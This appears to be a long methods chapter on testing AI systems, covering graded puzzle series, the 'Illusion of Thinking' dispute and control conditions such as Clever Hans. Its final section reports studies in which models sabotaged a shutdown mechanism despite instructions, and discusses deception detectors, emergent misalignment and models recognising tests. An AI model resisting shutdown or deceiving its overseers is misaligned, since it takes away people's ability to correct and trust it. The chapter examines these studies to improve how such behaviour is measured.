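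If the same number of items had used only one to four objects, System A would probably have passed them all (a ceiling effect), and the tester could have concluded only that its level is above four. In a floor effect, the items are so hard that the system fails them all, and the results give only an upper limit on its level. In both cases, systems with very different levels get the same score.

An item is most informative about the level when the chance of success, P, is near half. Its information is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at 50% success and about 0.01 at 99%. Estimating the slope also requires items on both sides of the level. The tester doesn't know the level in advance, so it makes sense to try a few items at widely spaced demands first and then put most of the items where success starts to fall.

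Results at a single level are imprecise when there are few items. With 25 items and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 10 points. A system that fails all 25 could have a true success rate of about 11%, and one that passes 10 out of 10 could have a true rate as low as 74%. Fitting a curve across the levels gives a more precise estimate, but only if the curve has roughly the right shape, so the tester should compare the fitted and observed rates at each level.

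Guessing raises the floor. For multiple-choice items with a guessing rate g, the usual formula is

P(success) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−a(c − d))).

With four options, g is 0.25 and success at the capability level is 62.5%. Using the 50% point instead would overstate system A's level by about a third of an object.

### When the number of discs also changes the number of moves

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

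A tester who adds discs to make the planning harder also makes the solution much longer. The table assumes that every move has the same chance of being right and that one wrong move spoils the solution.

| Discs | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
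| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |

Success falls from 88% with seven discs to 36% with ten, although planning skill is the same in every row. The drop comes from a constant error rate of one move in a thousand, even though the middle column looks like a sudden collapse when plotted against the number of discs.

Amalgamation means making an item harder by adding more easy steps. A long item requires a system to be reliable at every step, which is a different demand from planning. If a series of items raises both demands together, evaluators cannot tell which one caused the failures.

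The number of moves also grows at different rates as different puzzles get larger. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) derives the growth for three other puzzles often used alongside the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, the number of moves grows with the square of the number of checkers, and in Blocks World it grows in proportion to the number of blocks. River Crossing has no single formula. A system that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693 moves. It would reach that length between nine and ten discs in the Tower of Hanoi, at about 25 checkers of each colour, and at several hundred blocks. Because these sizes differ only in how many moves each puzzle needs, they would not show which puzzle the system understood best.

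### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

This problem was central to a widely publicised dispute in 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which generate a long intermediate text before they answer. The researchers, at Apple, chose puzzles because they could raise the difficulty in steps and check every move with a simulator. They used four:

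- the Tower of Hanoi;
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into a gap or jumping over a checker of the other colour;
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present;
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

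Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles of increasing difficulty, taking 25 samples from each model at each level. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better at medium difficulty, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to near zero on the hardest puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight discs. They concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

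Three further findings supported their case. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to generate less intermediate text, although they were mostly well below their length limits. Giving the models a solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Puzzles with longer solutions were also not consistently harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

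Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was that longer solutions did not fit within the models' output limits. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each move takes about ten, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 12-disc solution but not the 13-disc one. Some models also stopped before they reached the limit. In one transcript Lawsen quotes, the model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

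Lawsen's most damaging objection was that some of the River Crossing items were impossible. The original test included puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution with the three-person boat it used. The scoring counted every answer to those items as a failure, including a correct statement that no solution existed.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. This shows that the models could produce the right algorithm, which is common in textbooks, but not that they could carry out all 32,767 moves themselves.

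The output limit alone cannot explain the original collapse. An early version of Lawsen's reply assumed that the models wrote out every intermediate list of moves, which would have exhausted the limit at six or seven discs. Lawsen later corrected this, accepted that the collapse came well before the limit, and argued instead that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write.

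Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in an appendix. They removed the items with more than 12 discs and noted that the first wrong move usually came early, at about move 40 of 255 with eight discs. They also dropped the River Crossing items with six or more pairs, describing them as less suitable for testing planning rather than as impossible. They argued that this did not affect their conclusion because the models were already failing with three pairs.

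To test whether random choice of words caused the errors, the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the most probable next token. The model failed at eight discs. With random sampling, it had solved 18.2% of attempts at eight discs and failed at nine. This counts against sampling as the main cause, but not against accumulated errors, since the most probable token can also be wrong. A success rate of 18.2% over the 255 moves needed for eight discs corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate, the model would solve the nine-disc puzzle about 3% of the time, so 25 failures in a row would be unsurprising. The extra length is therefore enough to explain the drop from eight discs to nine.

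The prompts that included an algorithm are also weaker evidence than they first appear. For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers supplied a standard recursive procedure, so the model only had to carry it out. For Checker Jumping, which they added to show that the result was general, the procedure was to try possible moves and backtrack from dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have had to search for the solution.

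The paper also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first error before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with ten, which is harder to explain by length. The shortest 12-disc solution begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the ten-disc puzzle, so a model with a constant error rate should get equally far in both on average. The position of the first error would vary a lot between runs by chance, so a few runs are weak evidence. If the averages over many runs also differ, the larger puzzle must affect the model in some way other than through the moves it has already made.

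### Reruns of the puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using ten trials per setting. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs, even though each answer was short, so a limit on the length of one answer can't be the whole explanation. Accumulated errors could still explain the failures, because the model had to get every move right across all the prompts. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving discs back and forth without finishing.

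River Crossing gave a very different result once the researchers used only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time. A hundred pairs take 197 trips, but the planning is no harder than for a handful. The smaller boat leaves few safe moves, so the model has to search for a solution, and success in this puzzle depended more on that search than on the number of trips.

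In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested Lawsen's suggestion that models stop early. They gave six models 30 Tower of Hanoi problems at each number of discs, up to 12, all within the models' output limits. A panel of language models sorted the failures into real errors and cases where the model abandoned the puzzle, saying it was too long or too complex.

| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up |
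|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

The first two were also the main models in the Apple study, so many of the failures there may have been refusals to continue, though the models might still have failed if they had gone on. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on successful solutions in which the model showed no sign of giving up. On seven-disc puzzles, which were not in the training data, signs of giving up fell from 63% of attempts to 34%, but the number of solved puzzles rose only from one to two out of 30. At five discs, the success rate rose from 77% to 83%. Giving up caused some of the failures, but most of the seven-disc puzzles remained too hard for this model.

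### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Another way to separate planning from length is to remove the need to plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Because the models were given both the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge (the dictionary), the task tested only how well they carried out the steps.

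If each step succeeds with the same probability p and one error ruins the task, the length at which success falls to a chosen rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

At a success rate of s = 0.5, METR's convention for time horizons, a model with 99% step accuracy can handle a task of 69 steps, and one with 99.9% can handle 693. A gain of less than one percentage point therefore makes the task ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

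The models became more likely to make an error as the task went on, so they did worse than a constant error rate would predict. Most were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The longer text could have caused the rise in errors, or the models' own earlier mistakes could have made new ones more likely.

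To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors. Larger models were much less affected by length but remained sensitive to past errors. In reasoning mode, Qwen3 models were not affected by past errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

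Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn while still succeeding at least 80% of the time. They found this limit by binary search, testing one length and then a longer or shorter one depending on the result. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Models that had to answer without intermediate text couldn't get beyond six. Because a sum can be split into parts and added in any order, these figures may not apply to tasks in which each step depends on the last. The researchers say success on their test is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

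They conclude that the models in the Apple study had the right plan but failed to carry it out, because the models followed it for many moves before going wrong. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested this on the Tower of Hanoi itself. They kept the number of discs at ten, supplied a rule for choosing the disc at each move, and asked for only the first c moves. They also shuffled the disc labels so that the model couldn't recite a memorised solution. With about 200 samples at each length, accuracy still collapsed as c increased, and failure to find the rule can't explain this because the rule was in the prompt.

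A constant error rate did not fit their results well. They propose that small errors in how a model attends to earlier text build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. This leads to a curve with two adjustable numbers, r for the rate of noise and q for the number of ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong:

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ the incomplete gamma function. When q is 2, this simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The curve stays near 100% for longer than a constant error rate would allow, and then falls faster. Suppose both curves pass through 50% at the same length. At half that length, the new curve gives 94% and a constant error rate gives 71%. At twice the length, they give 16% and 25%.

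The curve fitted most of the eight kinds of task that Raju and Netrapalli tried, including list reversal and multiplication. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, but it did once they made the model follow a fixed procedure. They suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. Any curve fitted to a graded series can fail in this way, because fitting one assumes that the system uses the same method on easy and hard items.

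Fixing the number of discs also leaves a small confound. The first 100 moves of the ten-disc puzzle involve only the seven smallest discs, so a longer run of moves still brings in more discs. The supplied rule makes this less important, but the model still has to track each disc's position.

### Newer models and wider batteries

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to six models and nine puzzles, each with five or more levels. GPT-5 Pro did best, getting about 80% of its answers right overall, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with over 70%. Only these two stayed reliable on the harder River Crossing levels. Averaged over all models and puzzles, accuracy fell most between levels 3 and 4. The test dates from April 2026 and does not cover later models.

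The ranking changed from puzzle to puzzle. At level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi, GPT-5 Pro failed and only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded. On logic puzzles in which the model assigns true or false to a set of variables, GPT-5 Pro succeeded up to level 6, while most of the others began to fail at level 3. On Sudoku, every model failed at every level, except for isolated successes by GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking at level 1. Because of this floor effect, the results can't separate the other four models.

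Utsho and colleagues interpret sharp drops as evidence of pattern matching, because they expected pattern matching to collapse abruptly and real reasoning to decline gradually. But the Tower of Hanoi table shows that performance also drops sharply as discs are added for a system that understands the puzzle perfectly and makes one slip in a thousand moves. They also score as "collapse" any answer that the model did not complete in a readable form, whether it ran out of room or lost track of the puzzle.

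The Rubik's Cube results show that a higher level may not raise the intended demand. All six models solved the first three levels, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6. The puzzles were meant to get harder as the number of scrambling turns increased, but the prompt listed those turns. A model could solve any of the puzzles by writing the list backwards and reversing each turn, without knowing anything about cubes.

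*A Cognitive Battery for Foundation Models* (2026) applies graded series to broader abilities. Its 25,390 items cover attention, learning, self-assessment, control of habitual responses, and reasoning about what other people believe. Each test raises one factor, such as the number of distractors, the number of rules in an invented grammar, or the number of layers in a belief about a belief. The aim is to check whether performance declines in the pattern that a theory of the ability predicts. The paper describes the design and leaves model scores to a later release. The same problem arises here, since extra distractors or rules also make the text longer. Adding neutral text to the easier items would keep the length constant.

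### Separating two demands that rise together

A tester who suspects that a series raises two demands at once, such as planning and length, can separate them as follows.

1. Calculate both demands for every item. If they always rise together, no statistical analysis of those items can tell their effects apart, and the tester needs new items.
2. Vary the length while keeping the planning easy. The tester can supply the rule and ask for 50, 100, 200 or 400 moves of the same puzzle, as Raju and Netrapalli did.
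3. Vary the planning while keeping the length fixed. In River Crossing, seven pairs with a boat for four can cross in 11 trips if one pair ferries the others. Three pairs with a boat for two also need 11 trips, but finding them takes a search.
4. Test short stretches and predict the whole. If a model completes 90% of 100-move stretches from positions throughout the ten-disc solution, a constant error rate predicts 34% for all 1,023 moves. A much lower result would point to something that happens only in long runs, such as a build-up of earlier mistakes or a decision to stop.
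5. Record how each attempt first went wrong. *LEAD* (2026) has models write both the move and the resulting position for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. This separates a badly chosen move from a good move followed by a mistake about where the pieces are. The tester should count early stops separately.
6. Fit both demands together. On the log-odds scale, a simple model is ln(P/(1 − P)) = k − b₁ × planning − b₂ × length, where b₁ and b₂ are the effects of each demand with the other held fixed. The tester can add an interaction term and check the forecasts on combinations left out of the fit.

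For step 4, *LEAD* also includes the shortest possible stretch, in which the model sees only the current position and makes one move. Single moves isolate each step completely, but predicting a long run from them takes a lot of data. One error in 1,000 moves gives an estimated accuracy of 99.9% per move and a 36% chance of completing the ten-disc puzzle, but the 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from 0.3% to 97%. With 100 errors in 100,000 moves, the interval narrows to between 29% and 43%.

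## Control conditions that test how a system succeeds

A system can pass every level of a graded series by a method the tester did not intend. For example, reversing the listed turns solves Utsho and colleagues' Rubik's Cube puzzles at every level. A tester could check for this by replacing the list with a description of the colours on each face. A model that can work out a solution should still solve the easiest puzzles, while one that only reverses lists should solve almost none.

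The changed puzzle is a control condition, a version of the task on which rival explanations predict different results. Designing one takes four steps.

1. List the explanations that fit the successes so far. The model may be working out a solution, reversing the list, or repeating a solution from its training data.
2. Derive a prediction from each, as a number where possible.
3. Build a condition in which the predictions differ. Leaving out the list separates the first explanation from the second, and newly generated scrambles separate the first from the third.
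4. Fix the decision rule before running the test. With 20 easy puzzles, the tester might count 14 or more solutions as evidence that the model works them out, 6 or fewer as evidence that it doesn't, and anything in between as undecided.

The more probable a result is under one explanation than under another, the more strongly it favours the first. If a model that works out solutions would solve 80% of the easy puzzles and a model that only reverses the list would solve 5%, each solved puzzle is 16 times as probable under the first explanation. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may have misread the description of the cube, and testers need other controls to check for that.

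The first step is often the hardest with AI systems, because they can succeed in ways that someone used to testing people would not think of. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz give the example of image classifiers, which sometimes recognise objects more accurately than people do. The classifiers rely mostly on textures and other surface patterns, and their accuracy can collapse when images are altered in ways a person would not notice.

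### Clever Hans

The best-known controls of this kind were run on a horse named Hans. In 1904, crowds in Berlin watched him answer questions by tapping his right forefoot. He appeared to do arithmetic, read, tell the time and recognise musical notes. A commission found no deliberate tricks and no involuntary signals of any known kind. Other observers attributed his answers to the questioner's tone of voice, smell, body heat or "thought-waves".

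In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he decided between these explanations. He first stated what he would conclude from each result. If Hans answered correctly when nobody present knew the answer, the examination would end and the owner, Wilhelm von Osten, would be vindicated. If Hans failed, he must be relying on some signal, and Pfungst would block one of his senses at a time to find it.

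Pfungst alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer, so that tiredness or strange surroundings could not explain the failures. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum.

| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers on cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
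| Finding a written word | 100% of 14 | 0% of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 94% of 31 | 10% of 31 |

Hans therefore needed something from the questioner. Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders, but Hans strained to see around them and sometimes succeeded. He answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 trials when he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort did not cause the difference.

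A control can fail by leaving in place the cue it is meant to remove. Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right when the questioner did not know the answers, but his keeper, who did know them, was standing nearby. Von Osten also insisted at first on smaller blinders, and with those Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see, which put Hans's accuracy without sight of the questioner at about 53% and would have made sight seem unnecessary.

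Pfungst then watched the questioners and found that they bent forward slightly after asking a question, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when Hans reached the right number, which stopped it. Most did not know they were doing it. To confirm that these movements controlled the tapping, Pfungst made them deliberately. He asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the 20th tap, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but did not move until the 14th tap, and Hans tapped 14.

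Pfungst concluded that Hans could not count, read or calculate. The trials in which nobody knew the answer show most directly that his earlier successes were not evidence that he could do these things. A horse that had learned to watch people might not bother to count even if he could. But Hans probably could not count, because his errors were large. When shown seven balls, he tapped nine and later 14.

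### Infants, helpers and hinderers

Controls can have their own confounds. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants aged 6 and 10 months a puppet show in which a wooden shape with eyes tried to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down. Nearly all the infants reached for the helper when they were offered both characters afterwards. They showed no clear preference in control scenes meant to test whether they simply liked upward movement. The researchers concluded that infants judge others by how they behave.

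In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012) noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top but not when the hinderer pushed it down, so infants might simply like the character they associate with bouncing. To test this, the researchers changed when the climber bounced, with 16 ten-month-olds in each condition.

| When the climber bounced | Prediction if infants judge behaviour | Prediction if infants like bouncing | Infants who chose the helper |
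|---|---|---|---|
| After being helped | Helper | Helper | 12 of 16 |
| After being hindered | Helper | Hinderer | 4 of 16 |
| Both times | Helper | No preference | 8 of 16 |

They guarded against a Clever Hans effect by having parents close their eyes and by using an experimenter who did not know which shape was which. The first row repeats the original study and can't separate the explanations. The second and third rows favour the bouncing explanation. A result of 12 out of 16 is weak evidence of a preference by itself, because infants choosing at random would produce a split at least that uneven 7.7% of the time (two-tailed). The difference between the first two rows is stronger evidence, with a probability of about 1.2% by chance.

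Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with new experiments testing whether the bouncing or the direction of the climber's gaze explained infants' preference. Subtle differences in Scarf and colleagues' version might have kept infants from seeing that the climber was trying to reach the top, and without recognising that goal they could not have seen the other characters as helping or hindering. Hamlin concluded that the climber's gaze toward the goal drove the preference.

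Both sides were explaining a preference that may not be reliable. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, a replication that drew on Hamlin's advice about procedure, 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* reports that in 2024, researchers at 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant difference between the choices. The question is still open for other scenes and measures. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a preference in a scene with a ball, measured by where infants looked rather than what they reached for.

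A tester should check that a result recurs in a large sample before designing controls to explain it. This check is much easier to do with a language model than with infants.

### Guessing and missing information

Luck is the simplest rival explanation for a success. On 50 questions with two options, a model needs at least 32 right answers (64%) before its score is significantly better than guessing at the 5% level. But the proper baseline is the best score a system can get without doing the task, which can be higher than the guessing rate. If the right answer is "no" for 35 of the 50 questions, a model that always answers "no" scores 70%. Similarly, Hans often tapped three whatever the question, so Pfungst gave little weight to a correct answer of three.

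In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight language models text versions of 13 kinds of psychological test and compared the results with published human data. To exclude models that could not do a task at all, they repeated each comparison with only the models that passed a minimum standard, which on many tasks meant beating chance. On a letter-matching task, 32 models passed, but 19 of them had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on matching and non-matching letters) below 60%. A model can therefore beat chance while doing only a little better than one that always gives the same answer, which would score 50%.

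Testers can get another baseline by removing the information a system is supposed to need. Pfungst found that Hans answered just as well when nobody asked a question, even silently, so the horse could not have worked out the answer from the question. With a language model, a tester can remove the passage from a reading test and keep the questions.

Suppose a model gets 80% of 100 four-option questions right with the passages and 45% without them. If it knows the answers to a share k of the questions without reading and guesses the rest, then

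k + 0.25(1 − k) = 0.45,

which gives k ≈ 0.27. The model can answer about 27 of the questions from general knowledge or from clues in the options, so those questions don't test reading. The tester shouldn't simply drop all 45 that it got right, because about 18 of those were lucky guesses. Repeating each question with the options in a different order would help to tell the two groups apart.

The model may also respond oddly to a missing passage, for example by refusing to answer, which would make the baseline too low. Substituting an unrelated passage keeps the format normal, but it may mislead the model.

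### New material

A model may also succeed because its training data contained the answers, or similar questions with similar answers. Testing it on material that could not have been in the data separates this explanation from the others, provided that the new material makes the same demands as the original test.

Some tests use puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" A 2023 paper reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of four sets of analogy problems, including this kind. Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis then rewrote the letter puzzles with invented alphabets, some with reordered letters and others with symbols instead of letters. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts that people solved the new versions about as well as the old ones, while the GPT models did substantially worse. The human results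 make it less likely that the new puzzles were harder in general, but they don't rule out a difficulty that affects only language models, such as trouble processing strings of symbols.

Keeping the tasks secret is a stronger control, because developers can't prepare for them. In a 2019 competition, developers trained AI agents to move around a simulated arena. They knew which objects could appear but not what the 300 tests, most of them drawn from research on animals, would be. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compares 30 of the agents with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of the tests. The agents did about as well as the children on basic navigation but significantly worse at taking detours and keeping track of hidden objects. Both groups did poorly on tests of tool use, so those tests could not show what the agents lacked compared with children.

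Once researchers publish new test items, a later model that passes may have learned from those items, so testers have to keep some items secret or generate fresh ones for each test.

### Items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer

A more targeted control looks like the original item but is built so that a suspected shortcut leads to a wrong answer. The best-known example for language models concerns false beliefs. In the original story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Someone reads the label without looking inside, and the model must say what that person believes is in the bag. Several models correctly answered chocolate, which suggested that they could reason about other people's beliefs.

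When a person sees an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", a model can correctly answer that the person expects chocolate either by tracking what the person knows or by repeating the label. The psychologist Tomer Ullman therefore made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. A model that tracks what people know should then answer popcorn. Voudouris recounts that the models still answered chocolate, as a model that repeats the label would.

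The models may have failed to realise that people can see through a transparent bag, which would be a gap in their knowledge of objects. A tester can check by asking whether someone looking at the bag could see what is in it. If a model says yes but still answers chocolate, this explanation fails. Some people might also assume that the story mentions the label because it matters, so the tester should give them the changed story too. Adults sometimes fail controls that look trivial. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* cites a study in which adults avoided a trap placed on top of a tube, where nothing could fall into it, although they knew that things don't fall upwards.

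Ullman's 2023 result concerns the models of that time, and more recent results on related stories are mixed. Hou and colleagues used stories in which a character has either a false or a true belief about where something is. The true-belief stories are a control, because a model that always answers as if the belief were false would get them wrong. The 54 models averaged 77% on false-belief stories and 89% on true-belief stories, so most of them were not relying on that shortcut. People scored 98% and 99%.

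Depending on how the items were presented, the models' average on the main items ranged from 78% to 88%, and the number of models with perfect scores ranged from 16 to 34. The models scored only 30% on additional check questions, but people scored only 67%, so some of these questions may have been confusing.

The same study includes a text version of the Stroop test, in which the task is to name a colour label and ignore a colour word shown with it. Reading the word gives the right answer only when the word and label agree. When they conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, and people's fell from 98% to 93%. On conflicting items, the models gave the word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters gave the word only 9 percentage points more often than people did, so larger models relied less on this shortcut.

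### Lures and ordinary items

A control can also show that a system resembles people for the wrong reasons. In the 2-back task, a model sees letters one at a time and must say "match" when the current letter is the same as the one two places back. In G, V, G, the last letter matches. In G, V, V, the last letter is a lure, because it repeats a recent letter from the wrong place. People mistake lures for matches more often than they mistake letters that haven't appeared recently, and Hou and colleagues found the same tendency in the models.

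The models' responses to ordinary non-matching letters suggest that their errors are less human-like than the previous comparison alone would indicate. A system that compares positions but is sometimes misled by familiar letters should rarely accept ordinary non-matching letters, while one that often answers "match" without comparing anything should accept many of them.

People accepted 7% of the ordinary letters, and the models accepted 33%. The models also answered "match" to real matches only 5 percentage points more often than to lures, compared with 37 points for people. The excess of false matches was almost as large when the researchers left out 16 models that gave nearly the same answer to everything, and it appeared in seven of the nine largest models.

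Only three of the models, all of which generate reasoning text before they answer, reached a balanced accuracy of 80%. The panel included no closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models could still see the earlier letters, so their errors don't measure the limits of memory. Since no people took the text versions, some of the differences may come from the format.

In another test, 54 models classified strings of letters and bet one or two sweets on each answer. Thirty-seven always made the same bet, which could have meant that their confidence never changed. The researchers reran the test on 51 of the 54 models with the bets labelled A and B, then swapped the letters. A model that chose by the size of the bet should have changed letters after the swap. Thirty models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, and only seven regularly followed the amount. The constant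 bets were mostly due to a preference for a label, so they were weak evidence about confidence.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A correct answer to a puzzle with only one solution also may not show which rule the solver used. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver infers a transformation from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on one set of these puzzles. Mitchell's group then tested o3, Claude and Gemini on ConceptARC, a simpler set in which each puzzle centres on a basic concept such as inside and outside. They asked each model for its rule as well as its grid.

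*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* reports that about 70% of the models' correct grids came with the intended rule. The other 30% came with a rule that didn't fit the demonstrations, or one that fitted them but missed the concept. People who got the grid right gave the intended rule about 90% of the time. Checking only the grids would therefore have overestimated how often the models had grasped the concept.

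One puzzle depended on the difference between horizontal and vertical. The rule o3 gave did not fit the demonstrations but happened to produce the right grid. Gemini's rule used the size of the numbers that stood for colours in the text version, such as 8 for light blue. This rule fitted every demonstration but produced a wrong grid for the test item.

This evidence depends on the models' own descriptions, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. The researchers argue that the descriptions are informative because they almost always matched the grids the models produced, including the wrong ones. But a model could also have chosen its grid first and then made up a rule to match. Assigning different numbers to the colours would be a more direct test. A model that uses orientation would still give the right answer, while one that uses the size of the numbers would change its answer.

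### Controls for safety-related behaviour

The same problem arises with apparent deception or self-preservation. In one set of experiments, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even though the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. They might have been protecting themselves or trying to finish the task under unclear instructions. A prompt that clearly gives the shutdown priority over the task would help separate these explanations. A later investigation found that ambiguous instructions and incentives to complete the task accounted for much of the behaviour.

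In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) discuss this case and propose a checklist for such studies. Researchers should write down two to five other explanations for the behaviour, such as role-play, confusion or a general loss of capability, and later report which ones testing did not rule out. They should also include negative controls, which resemble the behaviour but are not examples of it. For deception, these could be cases where a model says something false without trying to mislead anyone.

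They applied this idea to two deception detectors, programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Their negative controls included sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", a medieval peasant's mistaken beliefs, and an actor reciting a liar's lines. The detectors often flagged these harmless falsehoods as deceptive, so a high detection rate on real lies would not show that they recognise an intention to deceive.

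A second negative control concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Gupta and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on harmless but unusual material. They counted 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. A study that reports a similar rate after training on bad examples may be measuring the effect of unusual data.

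The scoring adds further uncertainty. When the researchers had different language models grade the same answers and moved the cut-off slightly, the measured misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. To attribute a difference to the training data, a tester should use the same grader and cut-off for the experiment and its control.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined how well published studies had dealt with such alternatives. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could make AI systems hard to control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances). Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments. Three researchers rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to,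 whether it covered that property fully, and whether its results would generalise to real use.

On the first question, they rated seven of the 25 studies reasonable, 15 doubtful and three insufficient. They rated none reasonable for generalising to real use. Neither study of self-preservation ruled out that the models were playing a role or following instructions. In one of them, the behaviour became much less common when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat to the model's values.

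The verdict on situational awareness depended most on a missing control. A model that recognises a public test may know that it is being tested, or may just remember the questions. Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence weakly against situational awareness. Stricter ratings would have changed this to strongly against, and more lenient ones to weakly in favour. Test items written after the model's training would help to distinguish awareness of being tested from memory of the questions.

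For most of the other properties, Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence "weakly plausible". They stress that this rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger. The studies cover models released up to mid-2025, so the ratings are of little use for judging newer ones.

### When to stop adding controls

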